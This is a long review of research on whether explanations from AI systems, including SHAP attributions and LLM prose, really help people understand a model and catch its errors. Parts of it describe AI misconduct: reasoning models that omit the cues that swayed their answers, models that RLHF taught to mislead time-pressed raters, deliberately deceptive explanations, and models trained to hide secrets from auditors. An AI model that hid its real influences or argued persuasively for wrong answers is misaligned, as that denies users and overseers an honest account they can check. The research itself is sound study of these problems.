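The researchers expected this format to mislead people because each SHAP value describes a fact's effect on a single prediction. The same fact can matter much more for one borrower than for another, depending on the rest of the file, so a rule someone infers from a few rows may fail on the next.

Forty people took part with a moderator on a video call, and 107 did the study online alone. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at each stage. A 4 meant they thought they knew which facts mattered more than others, and a 7 meant they thought they also understood how particular values affected the prediction and each other.

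| When people rated their understanding | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After trying to predict its output | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

In six of the test's eight questions, people chose the model's prediction from five ranges of risk. In the other two, they chose which of three borrowers the model rated most or least risky. People with a moderator got 2.85 questions right on average, and those online got 2.66. Guessing would give an average of 1.86. So people who thought they had a fair idea of how the model worked got only about one more question right than they would have by guessing.

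Chromik and colleagues conclude that people without technical training are prone to the illusion. The moderated group provides the better evidence, because its ratings fell when people tried to write down how the model worked, before they saw any results. Online, ratings didn't fall significantly until people learned how many questions they had got wrong. Bad news about a test would lower most people's ratings, so this later drop is weaker evidence of an illusion. The online participants also spent less time writing (6.7 minutes versus 10.9), and may not have tried hard enough to notice the gaps in their knowledge.

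The online group had already rated its understanding at 4.33 before seeing any explanation, and the SHAP colours added only 0.42. The colours may have improved people's predictions too, but nobody took the test without them. The study therefore shows that people felt they understood more than they did, but not that the explanation widened this gap.

### Does any reason do?

An explanation may affect readers partly just because it gives a reason, even an empty one. A placebic explanation looks like an explanation but gives no information, much as a placebo pill contains no drug. For example, a bank might write, "The system refused this application because its analysis of the file led to a refusal."

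The idea goes back to a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which someone asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. Adding "because I have to make copies" worked about as well as giving a real reason, and better than giving none. For a bigger favour, the empty reason no longer helped. In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues applied the idea to a program that gave nutrition advice. In their small laboratory study, people reported similar trust in the program whether its explanations were real or empty ("placebic").

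These experiments measured compliance and trust, so they don't show that an empty reason makes people feel they understand. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) cites newer work by Shymanski and colleagues that comes closer to showing this. Users in that work found placebic explanations as satisfying as ones they could act on.

Lukassen and colleagues also ran a placebic test with LLM explanations, but used LLMs in place of human readers. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote explanations of a model's forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use, then acted as the readers, making 2,730 judgments across five experiments. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any of the five tasks. The researchers report that the explanations raised the LLMs' stated confidence, and, based on the placebic test, they attribute this increase to the presence of text, regardless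 of its content. The explanations also made the LLMs worse at flagging unreliable forecasts based on unusual inputs.

An LLM's confidence score may respond to extra text in ways that a person's feeling of understanding does not, so these results are only a reason to run the same test on people. The first experiment's results are also less clear than the overall conclusion suggests. The LLMs estimated how far off each forecast was by choosing one of four error sizes. When they had the data, the SHAP values and the model's general error statistics, their average confidence was 3.81 out of 5. Adding the written explanation raised it to 3.92, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.62). Most of the rise from the starting level of 3.33 came from the SHAP values and statistics.

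Accuracy in that experiment was 41.7% without the written explanation and 39.2% with it. But 29 of the 60 forecasts had errors in the same category, so an LLM that always chose that category would have been right 48% of the time. If the LLMs couldn't do the task even with all the data, we can learn little from their results about whether the text would help a capable reader.

### Longer explanations

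A longer explanation can be more convincing even if the added text doesn't help the reader. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied how confident people were in an LLM's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions. In a university news release (UC Irvine, 2025), Steyvers describes the calibration gap as the difference between what LLMs know and what people think they know. Steyvers also describes a discrimination gap, which concerns how well people and models can tell right answers from wrong ones.

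People generally thought the LLM's answers were more accurate than they were. Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations and found that longer ones made people more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong. Confidence in an answer isn't quite the same as feeling that you understand the system, but it could easily contribute to that feeling if people take a long explanation as a sign that the system has considered the question carefully.

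Longer explanations can also contain more useful reasoning, as the step-by-step texts in the radiology experiment may have. An evaluator therefore has to check, as Steyvers and colleagues did, whether the added sentences help readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

They also reworded the explanations to sound less certain when the model's internal confidence was lower. This narrowed both gaps. But readers can use such wording as they would a confidence score, without following the argument, so the loan officer might understand the system no better than before.

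### Does it help to ask questions?

Questioning an AI might help people discover what they don't understand. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people, who judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their decision.

Some people had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP values, the smallest change to an applicant's profile that would reverse the prediction, and a tool for trying out other profiles. Others got explanations from the same methods in a conversation where they chose from a set of questions. In another version, an LLM agent powered the conversation, so people could ask questions in their own words and get fluent answers.

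The conversation improved people's understanding and trust more than the dashboard did, although the researchers describe both gains as limited. People overrelied on the AI with either interface, and the LLM agent made this worse. The experiment therefore fits better with the worry that a conversation gives the AI more opportunities to persuade than with the hope that it will expose a weak argument.

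Based on their results, He and colleagues suggest that the illusion of explanatory depth may be the cause, but they did not measure it directly. They could have asked people to explain how the AI assessed applicants, then checked whether those people rated their own understanding lower afterwards. If the people whose ratings fell most had also followed wrong advice most often, the interpretation would be much stronger.

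Other possible causes are that people found the LLM's answers more plausible, as the researchers also suggest, or liked a system that responded to their questions. These causes would call for different remedies. Asking officers to explain the system in their own words might correct an illusion of understanding, but it would help less if the LLM's argument still seemed sensible to them after they had repeated it.

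Just being able to ask for an explanation may create a false sense of knowledge. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know something if they can easily get it from a search engine or an AI. The essay predicts that such illusions will grow as these sources become easier to use. An officer with a chatbot on her screen could feel that she understands the system because she can ask for an explanation at any time.

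### When stories improve understanding

Readers who feel that a story has helped them understand are sometimes right. In the comprehension survey by Martens and colleagues, people who read an LLM's story picked the correct summary of a credit rating more than twice as often as those who saw a SHAP plot. A loan officer who misreads a chart can't use it to find a mistake, even if the chart is accurate.

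The test was easier than the one Chromik and colleagues used. A reader could choose the right summary by remembering the story, whereas predicting a new borrower's risk requires some idea of how the model treats other cases. The survey shows that people understood an explanation of one decision, but not that they understood the system.

Stories also did not make people agree with the model more often than plots did when people made the credit decision themselves. Readers may have understood the model's reasons better without knowing whether those were good reasons to refuse a loan.

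### Learning the wrong lesson from a right answer

An explanation can also leave people less able to do the task by themselves. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people to identify the architectural styles of buildings. Some had no help, some saw the AI's advice without an explanation, and others saw the advice with either a correct or an incorrect explanation. The researchers focused on cases where the advice was right but the explanation was wrong.

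Teams of people and AI classified buildings less accurately when the AI's explanations were incorrect. People who had received incorrect explanations also did worse when they later had to classify buildings without the AI. The researchers analysed how people described the task and found that incorrect explanations had led to flawed reasoning.

The usual measures of reliance would miss some of this harm. Suppose the lending system correctly refuses an applicant because of his debts, but the explanation cites his recent move. The officer upholds the refusal, which counts as calibrated reliance. She may also conclude that people who have recently moved are poor risks. If the system then wrongly refuses someone who has just moved, she will be less likely to object.

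An LLM can easily produce this combination because it can write a fluent justification for a correct answer without identifying why the answer is correct. The architecture experiment shows that such explanations can teach people the wrong thing, but it doesn't measure how often real systems produce them. It also used a task in which people could learn general rules from examples, and a reader who only wants the answer to a trivia question would learn fewer wrong rules from a bad explanation.

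### Why ratings mislead evaluators

A company choosing between two explanation designs might ask users which one they trust or prefer. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether the answers would identify the better design. Participants judged from a photograph whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients in a meal. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, explained its answers either by showing four plates it had classed as similar or by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

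In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In another, 65 people saw the AI's recommendations with explanations and made their own decisions. Everyone saw both kinds of explanation.

| What the researchers measured | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Trust while predicting the AI's answers, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| AI answers predicted correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Trust while making their own decisions, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
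| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People making decisions trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, and most said they preferred that version. But they caught more of its errors when it showed photographs of similar plates. The photographs could reveal what had gone wrong, as when the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. A company that relied on trust ratings would have chosen the version with which people caught fewer errors.

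A test of understanding would not have prevented this, because people predicted the AI's answers equally well with both designs. Their predictions weren't very good. The researchers had told them the true fat content of each meal, so anyone who assumed the AI was always right would have scored 75%. Buçinca and colleagues point out that people have to study the explanation when their task is to predict the AI, but can ignore it when they are deciding about a meal.

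How much attention people pay may also affect which design they prefer. The researchers asked 11 other people to think aloud while making the same decisions. Eight preferred the similar plates, contrary to the result of the larger experiment. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* suggests that talking made these people think harder about the explanations. The group was too small to settle the matter, but the result gives evaluators another reason to test explanations under normal working conditions.

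In one comparison, people who saw either kind of explanation trusted the AI more than people who saw only its recommendation (3.56 against 3.17), and they were also more accurate (74% against 68%, p = 0.02). This is one of the clearer benefits of explanations, although only 19 people saw the recommendation alone. The researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results. Trust and accuracy can therefore rise together, but an evaluator who measures only trust can't tell whether they did.

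Explanations can also raise trust when it should fall. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when misleading explanations hid its bias as when truthful ones revealed it.

Researchers still rely on ratings. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) asked 128 people to look at charts and heat maps explaining AI predictions in seven settings, including credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards. Each person saw the images once without text and once with text by GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model than most of the earlier experiments used. The text raised average self-rated understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and trust in the predictions from 3.76 to 4.01. An earlier run with 63 people and text by GPT-4o produced similar gains.

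People whose felt understanding rose more also tended to report a larger rise in trust. Truss and colleagues acknowledge two possible explanations, which ratings alone can't distinguish. The text may have helped people understand the images, or its logical tone may have given them an illusion of understanding.

The text also gave people reasons to trust the AI that were unrelated to the prediction in front of them. The researchers had told the LLM to include any accuracy improvements from the original studies, so the explanation of a circuit board ended with the finding that heat maps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. That is useful to know about the tool, but it doesn't help an inspector decide whether this board is faulty. Of the seven texts, the circuit-board one also produced the largest gain in felt understanding.

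Truss and colleagues recommend that future studies measure comprehension, error detection and reliance. Those studies could do much of this with the same materials. For example, they could show people a new circuit board and ask what the model will predict. They could also include some wrong predictions and see whether people with the text reject them more often.

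## Does the text say how the decision was made?

A loan officer who reads that a loan was refused because of an overdrawn account will usually take this as a report of what the system did. The explanation is faithful if that report is accurate. She can't tell whether it is faithful by reading it more carefully, and neither can people who rate explanations in surveys. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that anyone who already understood the model wouldn't need an explanation. Raters can therefore judge only how plausible an explanation is.

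Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate how a plausible explanation can be unfaithful with a program that learns to explain a model's decisions by imitating explanations people wrote. The program learns which reasons people usually give, and may give those reasons even if the model used others. They also describe a judge who reads a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and believes the explanation shows how the model reached it. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because it has legal consequences.

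An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Ribeiro and colleagues built a classifier that sometimes mistook a dog for a wolf because there was snow in the background. An explanation that cited the snow would be faithful, even though snow is a bad reason to call an animal a wolf. A more plausible explanation, about the animal's ears and muzzle, would have hidden the fault.

Researchers therefore test faithfulness by changing something and seeing what the model does. If an explanation names the overdraft as the main reason, removing it from the file should change the prediction. Sun cautions that such tests are indirect and their conclusions can vary between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to be unfaithful in some cases because it is simpler than the model it describes, so they would rather measure how faithful it is and in which cases. They would also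 test models that are supposed to be understandable by design, which Rudin prefers to post-hoc explanations.

### Turning three SHAP values into a story

Suppose a lending model gives a 30% risk of default to a reference applicant who has a job, good savings and no overdraft. It adds 8 percentage points for small savings. It adds another 24 if the applicant is both unemployed and overdrawn, but nothing for either alone. The bank refuses anyone above 45%. An applicant with small savings, no job and an overdraft gets 62%, so the bank refuses him.

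SHAP divides the difference between 30% and 62% among the three facts. Lukassen and colleagues give the rule that the scores must satisfy, which for three facts is

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃.

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for this applicant, φ₀ is the starting value, and each of the other terms is the score for one fact. To calculate a score, SHAP adds the facts in every possible order and averages the change that each one makes. The overdraft adds 24 points if unemployment came before it and nothing otherwise. Each happens in half of the orders, so the overdraft scores 12. Unemployment also scores 12, and small savings score 8. The total is 30 + 12 + 12 + 8, or 62. (In practice the starting value is usually an average over many applicants, but a single reference applicant keeps the arithmetic short.)

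The model itself may be wrong. For example, the applicant may have signed a contract for a new job, which would make 62% a poor estimate of his risk. SHAP would divide the estimate the same way whether it was good or poor, because it doesn't use information about whether he repays.

The attribution can then mislead even though the scores are exact. An officer who wants to know whether having a job would have changed the decision might subtract 12 from 62, get 50%, and conclude that the bank would still refuse the loan. But the two facts raised the risk only in combination, which the scores don't show. A job would therefore remove all 24 points, leaving a risk of 38%, and the bank would approve the loan.

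Finally, the LLM can introduce errors when it turns the scores into prose. It may reverse a sign or invent a detail, like the house in the GPT-4 story, and a comparison with the scores and the file can catch this. A causal story is harder to catch:

"After losing his job, he used up his savings and overdrew his account, which leaves him unable to repay."

This sentence contains all three facts and presents each as a risk, so it would pass a check of the features and their signs. But the SHAP values describe only how the facts moved the model's prediction. They don't show that unemployment led to the overdraft, which may have come first, or that an overdraft makes people default. An officer who believes the story might advise the applicant to clear his overdraft. That would lower his score to 38%, but it might not make him more likely to repay.

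### Planting a cue

When a model explains its own answer, there are no scores to compare the text with. Researchers can instead test the explanation by asking the model a question twice, the second time with a cue that favours a particular answer, such as a professor's opinion. If the model switches to that answer, the cue probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

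Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023 and found that models were influenced by cues, such as a suggested answer, that they never mentioned in their step-by-step reasoning. Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that they found Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cues that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Traces that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a trace's length did not show that it was complete.

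Young ran the test on 12 reasoning models that have been publicly released for anyone to run. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without cues that favoured a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a written cue changed the model's answer to the one the cue suggested. Another LLM, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning trace acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

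These rates look much better than the earlier ones, but they don't show that models have improved. DeepSeek R1 was in both studies and scored 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that more explicit cues, a broader definition of acknowledgment and updates to the model could explain the difference.

The scoring method also matters. Young's second method first searched each trace for telltale words such as "professor", then passed the unclear cases to three other LLMs.

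| Cue added to the question | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data marks this answer as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| An automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone stole this answer from the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

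The two methods differ most on the expert's opinion. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace relied on the cue, whereas the second method required only a single telltale word. So the models nearly always mentioned the professor, but often didn't make clear that his opinion had decided the answer. In the loan office, a similar trace might mention a manager's note in favour of refusal, then justify the refusal entirely by the applicant's savings.

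Most users read only the final answer and perhaps a summary of the trace. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of traces acknowledged the cue, compared with 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as the models suppressing what they had recognised, but the final answers may have been too short to include it. Either way, the reader doesn't learn about the cue. Participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment also found traces and summaries the least helpful explanations for understanding how the AI had reached its answer.

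Newer models still leave out influences, especially when those influences come from outside the user's message. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models, several released in 2026, information about a user's preferences and checked whether the trace recorded a decision to adapt the answer to them. All 15 models recorded this less often when the information came from a tool, such as an email search, than when it was in the user's message. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference. This is a concern for a lending system that searches emails and notes before making a recommendation.

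### What can't the test show?

A trace can leave out a cue without giving a false account of the rest. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the hint test confuses incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones, since no readable text can include everything that happens inside a large model. Many traces that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, including more than half of them in some models. Models also mentioned the cue much more often when given larger computing budgets, in up to 90% of cases in some settings. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that a missing cue doesn't prove a trace is unfaithful, not that all traces are faithful.

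An omission can matter as much as a falsehood to the loan officer. If a manager's note decided the case, a paragraph that mentions only savings will mislead her, even if savings played some part.

The test can also wrongly attribute a changed answer to the cue, because a model's low-confidence answers may change anyway. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using only questions that the model answers correctly without the cue, and a cue that suggests a wrong answer. The questions are also open-ended, so the model is less likely to give the suggested answer by chance.

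A good result is also limited, because an explanation that correctly mentions the professor's influence may still misreport everything else that affected the model's answer. In ordinary use, nobody knows what the explanation should mention, since the cause wasn't planted.

Other researchers test whether the model needs its written reasoning, or trace. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls reasoning faithful if the question influences the answer through the trace, and unfaithful if the model can bypass it. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), earlier studies found that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to perform well. But models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

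A post-hoc explanation can't pass this kind of test, because the answer exists before the model writes the explanation and so can't depend on it. The explanation may still describe the decision correctly.

### Can a reader predict the next decision?

Predicting what a system will do in a new case can test both a person's understanding and an explanation. In a test of counterfactual simulatability, a person or another LLM sees the model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to a changed version of that question, with and without the explanation. Nobody needs to know the true cause of the first answer to run the test.

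Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express the benefit as a share of the largest possible improvement:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If a predictor is right 75% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 5/25, or 20%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks such as predicting heart disease or a person's income bracket. For most tasks, the changed version was another record from the same data set that differed in at most two facts. Five LLMs served as predictors, and explanations from each of the 18 models improved their predictions, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11 to 37% of the possible gain. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the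 other models were stronger. They see this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

This is the best evidence that such explanations contain real information about the model. But 5 to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Someone who read only the first explanation would have thought that gender didn't matter.

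The income task gives little evidence that models hide socially sensitive reasons in particular. Explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to mislead all the predictors when a person's education changed, whereas changes in sex, race or age made almost no difference. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts.

These explanations may help people less than they help LLMs. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. After people saw its explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be due to chance. LLM predictors in the same study improved by about 15 to 30 percentage points. But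 on the questions that people also answered, an LLM's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so the LLMs' larger gains may not apply to a loan officer.

People did best when an explanation stated a rule that also applied to the new question. Sometimes a persuasive detail misled them. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous.

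### Does fluent prose help with prediction?

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares plain and fluent versions of the same attribution. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and an attribution method identified the sentence that most influenced each answer. One version inserted that sentence into a fixed template beginning "The model mainly relies on". GPT-4o-mini wrote the other version by rephrasing the same evidence more fluently. An LLM then predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage.

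| What the predictor received | Improvement in exact predictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Template with the most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| LLM's rewriting of the same evidence | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Model's explanation written after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning before its answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

The rewritten text read better but lost most of the benefit, perhaps because it left out wording that the predictor needed. This is a reason to show the original attribution next to a story like the one about the refused loan. But a second test, in which smaller models learned to imitate the ones that had answered, did not confirm the templates' advantage, while the step-by-step reasoning did well in both tests.

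Much of the benefit from a model's step-by-step reasoning extended to predictions of other models' answers. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. The reasoning seems to have helped the predictor mainly by clarifying the passage. So an explanation can score well on simulatability because it is informative about the subject, even if it reveals little about the model.

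### What does training reward?

Developers train many chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes a model more likely to produce responses like the ones human raters preferred. Raters can reward an explanation for being clear and convincing, but they can't directly reward it for correctly describing how the model reached its answer, because they can't see that process. If they also miss an error in the answer, training may reward a good argument for a wrong conclusion.

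In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024), people had a few minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages or its solutions to programming problems. RLHF made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks, and people accepted more wrong answers. The experiment shows that RLHF can have this effect, but not how large the effect is in today's chatbots, since people with more time or better tools might catch more of the errors.

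Training that rewards only the final answer can cause a related problem. As Young reports, Chen and colleagues found that even when reinforcement learning led models to exploit the cues more often, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. The reward is the same whether or not a model mentions the cue, so the training does little to encourage mentioning it.

These pressures make a high rating weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, though they don't make every explanation unfaithful. The models that Mayne and colleagues tested had been through modern training, and their explanations still helped other models predict their behavior. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that pursuing plausibility is an ethical issue, because a plausible explanation can convince people even when it is unfaithful or the model is wrong. Companies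 can create the same problem without training, by telling an LLM to make its explanation convincing.

### Text from inside the model

Some newer methods generate text from a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input, instead of asking the model for its reasons. An activation oracle is a second model that answers questions about these numbers, such as which concept they represent. A natural-language autoencoder describes them in free text. A sparse autoencoder splits them into simpler features, each with a short written label.

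Researchers often test these tools in auditing games. They train a model to hide something, such as a secret word, then see whether a tool helps an auditor discover it. The tools have done well, but a secret added this way may be unusually easy to find because it shows up as a concept absent from the conversation.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested the tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 model had to explain a piece of code that contained this function:

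```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

With a max of 10 and a min of 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma answered 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts, and in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed max and min to a and b. Gemma apparently relied on the usual meanings of the names instead of following the arithmetic.

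The researchers used an AI agent to collect many such cases. They then asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a particular change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Claude either saw only the conversation or could also use one of the three tools. None of the tools improved its predictions, or those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but it almost never connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's output identified that part of the prompt as the cause for only 0.6% of the changes that affected the behaviour. This result is more credible because the researchers had helped develop some of the tools. It doesn't show that activations lack the information, and the tools may still be useful for other questions. But no simple experiment could check a tool's answers to the hardest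 questions, such as whether a model secretly suspected that it was being tested.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their own behaviour. The explanations helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones with specific, confident claims that were often wrong. Models trained instead to predict their own behaviour did no better than another model trained on the same evidence. This seems to conflict with the self-knowledge that Mayne and colleagues reported, but the two studies used different tests, and Karvonen and colleagues tested self-prediction in only two small models.

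Rerunning the model with a changed input may be more reliable than any explanation of it. An officer who wants to know whether a job would have changed the refusal can add one to the file and run the system again. This would have revealed the combined effect that the three SHAP values did not show. It works only for changes she thinks to try, and an explanation could still help by suggesting some.

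### A faithful account of a wrong answer

Rerunning the model shows what it would do, but not whether its decision is right. A faithful explanation has the same limit, because it would be identical for Fok and Weld's two applicants with the same file, and the officer still couldn't tell which of them would have repaid.

A faithful explanation helps when the reader can recognise the true reason as bad. A programmer who learned that Gemma had relied on the names max and min would have reason to check the range. But "he was unemployed and overdrawn" sounds like a good reason to refuse a loan, even when the applicant would have repaid.

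An explanation can also be unfaithful when the answer is right. Young cites Cornish and Rogers's study of logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek R1 reported fewer than 2% of the helpful hints it received. A model that takes an answer from a hint may still write out a valid solution that a reader can check.

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an extreme case, a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. But users would find the words more convincing than the punctuation, so they would tend to accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones.

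## Can explanations be designed so that readers catch errors?

Nobody can build Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system of highlighted words and punctuation, because it depends on knowing which answers are wrong, and a developer who knew that would correct them. Real designs have to help readers catch errors without that information.

An explanation that argues only for the system's answer gives readers little help in judging whether that answer is right, because an LLM can write a fluent case for either side. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT argue both for and against the claim that Joe Torre's 2,326 wins rank him third among baseball managers. Both arguments cited Wikipedia, but the first ranked him third and the second ranked him fifth, which is correct. Someone who reads both can see that one must be wrong, which a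 reader of only the first would have no reason to suspect.

### Fact-checking with one argument or two

Si and colleagues gave 80 online workers 20 claims each, half of them false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to be as misleading as possible. One group of 16 saw only the claims. With each claim, a second group also saw ten relevant Wikipedia passages, a third saw a ChatGPT paragraph giving a verdict with reasons, a fourth saw two ChatGPT paragraphs arguing for and against the claim, and a fifth saw both the passages and the verdict paragraph. ChatGPT wrote its text from the same passages, and its verdicts were right on 78% of the claims.

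The table shows how often people's answers matched ChatGPT's verdict, based on the published accuracy figures. Only people given a one-sided paragraph saw that verdict. The last column gives d′, the measure of discrimination.

| What people saw | Matched right verdicts | Matched wrong verdicts | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 51% | 0.25 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% | 0.91 |
| One-sided paragraph | 87% | 65% | 0.74 |
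| Two-sided paragraphs | 73% | 44% | 0.76 |
| Passages and one-sided paragraph | 87% | 57% | 0.95 |

Readers of the one-sided paragraph took about one minute per claim and got 74% right, while people with the passages took two and a half minutes and got 73% right. But when ChatGPT was wrong, the paragraph's readers judged only 35% of claims correctly, compared with 49% for people who had no help.

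Adding the opposing argument made readers much less likely to accept ChatGPT's mistakes, but also less likely to reach the right verdict when ChatGPT was right. Both changes were statistically significant. They almost cancel out in d′, which measures how well readers told ChatGPT's correct answers from its mistakes. This suggests that two-sided text made people less ready to agree without making them much better judges. With 16 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement. The two-sided text also gave no verdict, which may explain some of the drop in agreement.

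People usually decided by judging which paragraph was more convincing. In about a quarter of their comments, they said both paragraphs supported the same answer. For example, one false claim depended on there being only one verified sled from the film *Citizen Kane*, but both paragraphs mentioned more than one. A failed attempt to argue the other side can therefore be a useful clue.

Readers of one-sided text had fewer clues of this kind. When they overruled a wrong verdict, it was most often because the paragraph contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT rejected a claim that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then said he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx.

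People who had both the passages and the one-sided paragraph took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they seem to have read the passages. They still matched ChatGPT's wrong verdicts more often than people with the passages alone (57% against 46%). Si and colleagues conclude that the paragraph adds nothing useful to the passages, though their groups were too small to rule out a benefit. When the search missed some of the evidence needed, both sources got worse. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 67.6%, and the passages gave readers less evidence for catching the additional mistakes.

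### When the explanation is meant to deceive

ChatGPT's wrong paragraphs in that experiment were accidental, but Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) generated false explanations on purpose for *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*. They had GPT-3, an older model, complete both "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because" for the same statement, then selected the best results. The honest and deceptive explanations did not differ significantly in length, tone or reading level.

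In the experiment, 1,192 Americans rated how true 20 news headlines or trivia statements were, saw the AI's verdict, and could then change their rating. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Wrong verdicts on headlines misled people more when they came with explanations, and the deceptive explanations were more persuasive than the honest ones. Scoring well on a test of reflective thinking did not reliably protect people from being misled.

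Bad logic did make the deceptive explanations less credible. In this study, an explanation is logically valid if its reasons, if true, would be enough to establish the verdict. One explanation supported a headline that the news channel Newsmax planned to expand by stating that the channel had backed Donald Trump and hired his former campaign manager. Both statements could be true even if the channel had no plans to expand. A reader can notice this gap without knowing anything about Newsmax, so checking the logic is one of the few checks that work on an unfamiliar subject.

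At least one published example has its labels reversed. The paper lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and treats an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange, so people who believed this explanation were right. One trivia item cannot account for the results on news headlines, but other errors like it would make deception look more persuasive than it is.

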